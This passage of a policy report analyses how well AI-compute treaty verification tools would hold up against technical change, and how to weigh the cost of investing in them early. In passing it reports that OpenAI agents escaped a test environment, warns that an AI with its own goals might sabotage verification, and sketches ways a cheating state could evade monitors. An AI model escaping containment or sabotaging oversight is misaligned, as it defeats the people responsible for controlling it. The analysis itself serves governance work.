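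Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. But these decentralized projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models.

In a 2026 test, about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares it to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. Each participant's chips cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, so renting the chips for all 20 participants would have cost about $1,000 an hour.

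Cruz's own company, Macrocosmos, began training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older chips in five American data centres. He reports about 65% of the speed the chips would have reached in one place, not counting pauses to combine copies of the model. Macrocosmos stopped the test after two days to save money. At the $1.25 an hour he gives for each chip, those two days would have cost about $2,900. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the test had completed about 1/1,500 of the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. It showed that the connections work, but it did not produce a finished model.

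Epoch AI doubts that projects training models over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. A state that already owns the chips doesn't have this problem. Scher and Thiergart say that a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford to split a training run across 20 hidden sites, even if that added 30% to the cost.

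The real penalty might be larger. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one, which a major power could still afford. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that nobody has clear measurements of how the overhead grows with larger models and more distant sites.

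Training with less communication also weakens limits on bandwidth, so only very strict limits can still work. In the earlier example, a group of 128 chips had a connection just fast enough to send out text, and each training step took 58 days. If the group shared its results only every 500 steps and used 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the average would fall to 42 minutes per step, and a long run would still take years. But if the connection were 1,000 times faster, the average would be 2.5 seconds, and the limit would barely slow training.

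Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, reducing the permitted size of such clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. He concedes that a competent cheater might evade detection by the providers, and that lower limits mean more intrusive searches.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Since about 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the approaches that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more computing than adjusting the weights.

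In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning project run over the internet, the chips generating the model's attempts at problems used four times as much compute as the chips updating its weights, according to Epoch AI. A detector that recognised only weight updates would have missed about 80% of the computing. The attempts can also come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so the two groups of chips can be far apart. One data centre could run only inference while supplying attempts to a forbidden training run elsewhere.

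INTELLECT-2 isn't typical, because its designers moved work towards inference. No leading AI company seems to publish its own split between inference and other work. But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* expects these two to take up much of the compute in very large future projects.

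Inference-only chips and sensors that tell training from inference are less useful when inference outputs are used for training, because both tools assume that inference is harmless. Taps and recomputation are less affected. A verifier that has fingerprints of a data centre's outputs could ask the prover to account for a sample of them and check whether they went to customers or into another model's training. A treaty would also have to count the compute used to generate outputs for training towards any limit on training.

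Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, because inspectors would already be watching those.

### Checking limits on automated AI research

Automated AI research is harder to detect than reinforcement learning. An AI system doing research reads papers, writes code and starts experiments, and most of this looks the same at the chip level as helping a customer with ordinary programming. Yet IFP's version of pacing would need a limit on such research.

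Barnett describes two ways to check inference if dangerous models already exist. Verifiers could look for forbidden kinds of work or confirm that chips run only approved models.

Checking which model is running is the easier of the two technically, because DiFR and FlashProve were built for much the same task. But this check helps only if approved models are bad at AI research. That may be impossible for a model that companies also sell to programmers, since AI research consists largely of programming.

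Detecting forbidden work requires examining what people ask the models to do. An AI inspector inside the trusted cluster could read a random sample of requests and report how many concerned AI research. If 1% of requests did, and the inspector recognised 90% of those but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, fewer than a third of the flagged requests would be real violations. A cheat could also divide a project into small programming tasks that look innocent individually. Choussat and Khoja's human inspectors, who could read a company's messages and work logs, would have a better chance of seeing what the tasks were for.

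Limiting experiments may be more practical than reading requests. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If so, verifiers could slow automated research by capping the size of experiments, using the same tools that check training. Epoch AI is unsure how much the need for large experiments limits progress. Better data, for instance, might improve models without many of them.

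None of these checks would find a hidden site, which could be very small. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight chips, 1,000 hidden chips could run 125 copies, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. Governments also can't solve the problem by ordering a company to delete the model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

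For this reason, Barnett would rather stop companies from training such a model in the first place. Based on the forecasts in the previous section, that could leave very little time.

As a different kind of safeguard, Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think engineers could probably do this for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The owner of a hidden copy could also try to train the refusal away.

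### New kinds of chip

Most verification plans need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the one in American export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. American officials have already had to revise that definition as chips changed.

If ordinary gaming hardware could contribute to large training runs, verifiers would have to either leave a serious gap in their coverage or intrude seriously into private homes. Macrocosmos hopes to add gaming cards and Apple computers to its network, but for the large models this is still only a plan. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice any attempt to pool that many consumer machines.

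Variety among data-centre chips is a more immediate problem. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China is trying to replace Nvidia's. Tools that depend on Nvidia's certificates or on the power use of an H200 would need a new version for each type of chip. Taps need less adaptation because they copy traffic instead of relying on the chip, although recomputation still works best on the same type of chip that the prover used.

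Barnett also thinks it is unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without today's giant factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### States with highly capable AI

Engineers are designing verification tools to resist today's attackers, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these tools may fail against a state with highly capable AI. They cite a RAND study of data-centre security in which the most dangerous attack takes roughly 1,000 people several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few governments can mount such an attack now. A state with AI as good as human experts might assign 100,000 AI workers to a single operation, and more states could afford to try.

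Such a state could search firmware for flaws, find better ways to disguise training, and work out how to extract keys from chips. Scher and Thiergart add that very advanced AI might break the cryptography behind signed reports, or invent ways to make chips outside the monitored factories. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from an isolated test environment, which shows that AI has some skill at defeating security measures.

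Hardware makes the problem worse because states can't replace it quickly. Engineers may be able to fix a software flaw in weeks, but replacing flawed silicon would take about four to eight years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimates for FlexHEG.

The same AI could also help verifiers. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could use it to strengthen some tools and test models more thoroughly. Two governments that distrust each other could each have thousands of AI workers attack a proposed device before either installed it. This would help most with software, because it is easier to repair than hardware and defenders gain little from finding a flaw they can't repair. Scher and Thiergart also warn that an AI system with its own goals might sabotage the verification it was supposed to protect.

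They don't think anyone can design tools now that would withstand superintelligence. That seems right, but the tools can still be useful. Their main use may be to enforce a deal that keeps either side from reaching superintelligence, in which case the tools would only have to withstand the AI that exists while the deal lasts.

### Which tools would survive

The table ranks the main tools by how useful they would remain after each change. The ranking is a judgement based on how the tools work, because nobody has tested them against most of these changes.

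| Change | Survives best | Survives partly | Suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability needs fewer chips | Whistleblowers and interviews | Chip registers | Satellite and power searches |
| Training spreads over many sites | Chip registers | Taps with recomputation, strict bandwidth limits | Satellite and power searches |
| Development uses more inference | Taps with recomputation | FlexHEG | Training detectors, inference-only chips |
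| AI does the research | Inspectors inside laboratories | Checks on which model is running | Training detectors, inference-only chips |
| New kinds of chip appear | Whistleblowers and interviews | Taps with recomputation | Features built into particular chips |
| States have highly capable AI | Inspectors on site | Software that engineers can update | Security fixed in the hardware |

Taps with recomputation do best among the technical tools because they depend least on what the chips are doing. Chip registers help find the sites that taps can't cover, but they become less useful as the number of chips needed for a violation falls towards the number missing from the records.

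People adapt more easily than devices. An inspector can ask about a new training method soon after hearing of it, and an employee can report a violation that no sensor was designed to detect. But if AI replaced most researchers, inspectors might have to depend on records written by AI systems.

Inference-only chips look like the riskiest investment because they rely on the distinction between training and inference, which is already becoming less important. They could still make it much harder to train a very large new model, which is the main aim of the hardwired pause.

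### Designing for change

Some designs allow for later changes. FlexHEG has a secure update mechanism, so two governments could agree to lower a limit on training compute without replacing the hardware. If the limit started at 10²⁴ operations and training methods became three times more efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years to prevent developers from reaching the same capability. The treaty could include a schedule for reviewing the limit, so that each change wouldn't require a new negotiation.

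Even updated rules would be difficult to enforce. MIRI's draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. If governments reduced that number at the same rate, the limit after two years would be a single chip. The rule would then affect individual machines as well as data centres, and far more people would resist it.

A tool also lasts longer if it doesn't depend on one kind of work. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the checking is the same for many rules, because the verifier must establish which models, data and code the prover used before testing them. Recomputation suits this approach because the verifier reruns whatever program the prover declared, and so can check even a training method invented after engineers built the trusted cluster.

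Checking AI work by rerunning it requires work that the verifier can repeat. AI agents that browse the web or use other companies' software are harder to check because the websites and software may have changed by the time of the rerun, so the prover would have to save everything the agent received. Other methods depend more on current practice. DiFR relies on the way language models choose their next token, and Kimpson's current monitor needs a new reference recording whenever the permitted work changes.

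Engineers can make verification tools easier to update by keeping their parts independent, so that a data centre can replace a power sensor without removing the network tap or the software that analyses data from both. Faster cables will require faster taps, but the rules for sealing a tap and checking its fingerprints could stay the same.

Skills and procedures may last longest. Inspectors who have learned to count chips, protect secrets and investigate a false alarm can still do these things with new equipment. The Group of Scientific Experts replaced its technology several times without having to work out again how rival countries could share data.

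### What would make the work obsolete

Most present tools would be useless if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, Barnett's example of a point where controls on computing would fail. Under the simple formula above, the number of chips needed would fall from 100,000 to one in about ten years if progress is 3-fold a year, and in five years if it is 10-fold. Long before that, verifiers would have to monitor so many small clusters that governments might give up.

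The release or theft of a dangerous model could have the same effect much sooner. Once its weights were on thousands of private computers, the danger would remain even if a verifier could prove that every large data centre was following the rules, and a tool that checks training would come too late.

Barnett rates efficiency gains and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks states could recover if a monitoring method were defeated, because they could demand fuller access or switch the chips off until they had a better method. He also warns that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may learn how many untracked chips are too many, or how capable a model is too capable, only after they have passed the limit.

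## Whether early investment is worth its cost and risks

Governments that pay for verification now could waste the money. Rivals may never want a deal, and the tools may arrive too late or no longer suit how companies develop AI. Supporters reply that the money buys option value, which is the value of being able to choose something later, even if no one ends up choosing it. Economists have studied option value since the 1970s, but their best-known results mostly support waiting.

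### Option value and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers choices such as whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, and the owner will know more about its benefits later. An owner who waits can use that knowledge to choose between the two, so preserving the land for now is worth more than a comparison of average benefits would suggest.

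Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, applies similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs $880 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $220. If the company waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, and the expected profit is worth $350 today. Being able to wait is worth the difference, $130.

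Arrow and Fisher's version of option value has the form

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the uncertain payoffs of two choices, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average payoff to someone who chooses after learning more, and the second is the payoff to someone who must choose beforehand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that Arrow and Fisher's version is formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning is worth to someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from waiting. In the factory example, learning is worth $150 and the delay costs $20, so the net gain from waiting is $130.

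Waiting has some value for verification too, because governments would learn more about whether rivals want a deal and how companies will develop AI. But Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that irreversibility can be a reason to wait or a reason to act. A government can't recover money it has spent on pollution controls, but it may not be able to reverse the pollution either. Similarly, a government can't recover money spent on verification devices that go unused, but if it waits, it may permanently miss a chance for a deal, or a dangerous model may spread until nobody can delete every copy.

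The factory example also assumes that the company can build as soon as the price rises, whereas verification tools take years to build. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when projects are quick to build, but can encourage it when they are slow. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, in the special case where the delay is long enough and the investor values future money as much as present money, the best plan is the same as if the future were certain. These are models of ordinary investment, so they are only a rough guide to arms control.

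### A rough calculation

The expected gain from starting now instead of later is

q × (r₁ − r₀) × m × V

Here q is the chance that rivals seek a deal, r₁ is the chance that the tools are ready if work starts early, r₀ is the same chance if it starts late, and m is the chance that the tools suit the way companies are then developing AI. V is the gain from a deal that uses the tools over the best deal possible without them.

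Suppose q is 0.15, r₁ is 0.5, r₀ is 0.2 and m is 0.6. The readiness chances, r₁ and r₀, are close to the earlier estimates for starting in January 2027 and January 2029, while q and m are guesses. With these values, q(r₁ − r₀)m is 0.027, so spending $1 billion pays off if V is more than about $37 billion. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the guesses.

| Case | q | r₁ − r₀ | m | V needed to repay $1 billion |
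|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting values | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $37 billion |
| Deal less likely | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $111 billion |
| Deal more likely | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $19 billion |
| Early start helps less | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 | $111 billion |
| Tools less likely to fit | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $74 billion |
| All three pessimistic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $667 billion |
| All three optimistic | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $8 billion |

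V is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what states would do without the tools. Suppose they would switch off all 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each chip costs as much as an H100 and lasts four years, their owners would lose about $158 billion a year. A narrower deal that kept a quarter of the chips working for one year would repay the $1 billion. If states would otherwise have no deal, V also includes any reduction in the risk of catastrophe and could be far larger.

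But if Choussat and Khoja are right that inspectors inside AI companies could already enforce detailed rules, V is mainly the value of the secrets that better tools would protect. V could even be negative, because a deal might delay new medicines or economic growth without preventing any disaster. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that pacing's benefits outweigh its disadvantages.

The calculation treats the whole $1 billion as an extra cost. A late starter might have to spend the same amount, though only if rivals sought a deal. Waiting would then save an average of $850 million rather than the full $1 billion, and the required V would fall from $37 billion to about $31 billion. But engineers who start later would know more about how companies develop AI. If this raised their chance of building tools that fit from 0.6 to 0.8, the required V would rise from $37 billion to $48 billion.

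Building the tools early might also change q. If it raised q from 0.15 to 0.20, V would need to exceed only $24 billion. But if China saw the programme as preparation for spying and q fell to 0.10, V would need to exceed $83 billion. If q fell below 0.06, starting early would be worse than starting late even if it were free. The way governments build the tools may therefore matter as much as how soon they start.

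### Uses that need no treaty

Verification tools would have some uses even if no treaty ever came. IFP compares the AI market with the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant to buy because they couldn't tell how worn a car was. AI customers similarly find it hard to check which model they are using or what happens to their data.

Confidential computing could help with both problems. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, where participants could inspect a program and then run it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. He thinks the method could work at scale today. It could also let outside evaluators, who can usually only ask a model questions, examine its weights and training data. He expects companies to save money by using one system to show that they comply with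 industry standards, national laws and international agreements.

Governments can often enforce domestic rules without new tools, but might find them useful for exports. IFP suggests selling tamper-resistant chips together with AI models that run only on those chips, so that American companies could sell to more countries without losing control of the models. But after the H20 dispute, exports are also the use most likely to make China distrust the tools.

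Agreements between companies could be useful practice for a treaty. For example, IFP suggests that companies could check that none of them trains its models on research into making viruses more dangerous, without seeing the rest of one another's data. A company might not accept such a limit alone, but could if its competitors did too. Harack thinks companies have a shared interest in safety rules because an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl could threaten all of them, whoever caused it.

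If these uses were worth $400 million, the V needed to justify a $1 billion programme would fall from $37 billion to $22 billion. But while confidential computing and proof of which model is running already have potential customers, network taps between chips have few uses outside an agreement. IFP also thinks no company has the skills, resources and incentives to develop secure verification hardware by itself. This suggests the commercial benefits are real but too small, or too widely shared, to pay for the whole programme.

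### Low-regret policy and radical optionality

IFP proposes five tests for policies that governments are unlikely to regret. A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proves harmless. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

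Verification research passes these tests fairly easily, because a prototype or a prize competition restricts nobody. Fitting devices to every AI chip before a treaty is harder to justify. Devices that added 1% to the price of 20.2 million H100s would cost about $6 billion. They would also burden a lot of harmless work and give whoever controls them new power over it.

A more ambitious position, called "radical optionality", is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Harvard Law School announced a talk under that name in April 2025 (*Radical Optionality*, 2025). Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published the fullest statement a year later in *Radical Optionality*. Their argument assumes that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that its effects are very uncertain,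 that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for this takes years.

Winter and Bullock's position is radical because they argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on measures of this kind. They think that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over.

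This argument is a good reply to the objection that most of the money will probably be wasted. It is less useful for choosing between projects, because many of them have a 5% chance of helping a little. Governments can also hire only a limited number of engineers who understand both AI chips and state espionage.

Winter and Bullock also don't apply the argument to treaty verification. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, better government hiring and protection for model weights, all of which would help a future verifier, but they don't include monitoring chips for a treaty. They think an international ban on frontier AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future. Someone could accept radical optionality and still give verification hardware low priority.

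### Surveillance, false confidence and other harms

A tool that shows a rival what a data centre computes could show a country's own government the same thing. If it can also switch chips off, an official could use it to punish a company. Winter and Bullock take this kind of danger seriously, citing a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic in which, in their view, the government appears to have abused emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They rely on oversight by elected politicians, and prefer measures that help governments protect citizens without also helping governments threaten them. By that standard, a device that reports only "pass" or "fail" is much safer than a remote off switch.

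IFP argues that good verification would reduce surveillance, because companies could prove things about their models without handing them to an auditor. This would be true if governments used the tools instead of more intrusive oversight, but they might use both.

Weak tools could also create false confidence. Harack, for example, would not rely on confidential computing against the United States or China. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a rival secretly defeats the tools, and that the honest side then loses as much as it would have gained from a working deal. The expected benefit falls by half, so the V needed to repay $1 billion doubles to $74 billion. If the chance is 50%, the expected benefit is zero.

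Verification tools could create false confidence, so they need hard testing, and an early start leaves more time for it. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack its proposed pilot data centre. A government that first bought its tools in a crisis would probably know much less about their weaknesses. But officials who have spent years and $1 billion on a system may not want to admit that it has failed, so the testers should be independent of the people who built it.

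Verification also competes with other safety work for money and people. IFP's report proposes spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for dangerous germs, and $1 billion would fund that for more than 12 years. Such a system would help against natural epidemics as well as AI-designed ones, and would not need China's agreement. The competition for people may be the bigger problem, because a specialist who can protect a network tap from a foreign government could also protect a company's model weights. The verification field is currently so small that doubling it would take few people from other work, but the objection would be stronger for a programme that needed thousands of engineers.

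Politicians could use the promise of better tools as an excuse for delay, saying they support a deal once verification is ready and then repeatedly finding reasons why it isn't. Radical optionality could be abused in the same way, since it asks governments to hold back from heavy regulation while they prepare. Bullock (2026) accepts that people who want strict rules now will think it doesn't go far enough, but argues that it would still improve on the status quo. Governments could guard against delay by agreeing in advance what would trigger action. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines with risk thresholds and the responses to them. If AI crossed a threshold before the tools were ready, governments could fall back on inspectors or a halt.

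The leading state worries that making a deal easier will increase the pressure to give up its lead. Having verification tools doesn't oblige it to sign a deal, though allies and voters might find a refusal harder to accept once a deal was practical. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the American frontier. If the United States slowed down alone, it could lose that lead within a year, whereas a verified deal would slow China too. A verified slowdown is therefore safer for the leading state than one based on trust, but this won't persuade a state that doesn't want to slow down at all.

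IFP would combine verification research with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to protect the American lead in AI. This would give the United States more time and leverage, but it might also make China less willing to cooperate on verification tools.

### Staged funding or one large commitment

Governments can commit the $1 billion in stages. Suppose that a first stage costs $100 million and shows whether the tools will fit future AI development, and that the chance they will fit is still 60%. The government spends the other $900 million only if the first stage shows that the tools will fit. The expected cost falls from $1 billion to $640 million, and V needs to exceed $24 billion instead of $37 billion.

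This assumes that the review causes no delay. If stopping to decide lowers the chance of having the tools ready from 50% to 40%, the required V rises back to $36 billion, and staging loses almost all its advantage. If V is above $40 billion, a single commitment is better than staging with that delay. Engineers should therefore keep working during reviews.

IFP's proposals are mostly suited to investment in stages. Its three-year plan to prototype secure chip hardware would cost only about $30 million. IFP suggests either a DARPA programme, which could fund competing teams, or a single dedicated organisation, which might move faster. Prizes limit the risk further because funders pay only for results.

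Hard evidence of how the tools perform would be the most useful basis for deciding whether to continue. Before paying for a pilot data centre, for example, a government could require that independent attackers had failed to defeat the prototype, that it didn't slow the chips much, and that Chinese engineers had been willing to examine it. A missed target wouldn't always justify cancelling everything. If an enclosure failed but a network tap worked, the government could move the money to the tap.

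Short funding stages suit equipment better than staff. Winter and Bullock note that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to share information. Specialists are unlikely to leave good jobs for a project that might close after its first review, and a laboratory that loses its team can't rebuild it in a few months. A sensible compromise would be to give a small core of engineers and inspectors secure funding for five years or more, and decide on expensive equipment one stage at a time.
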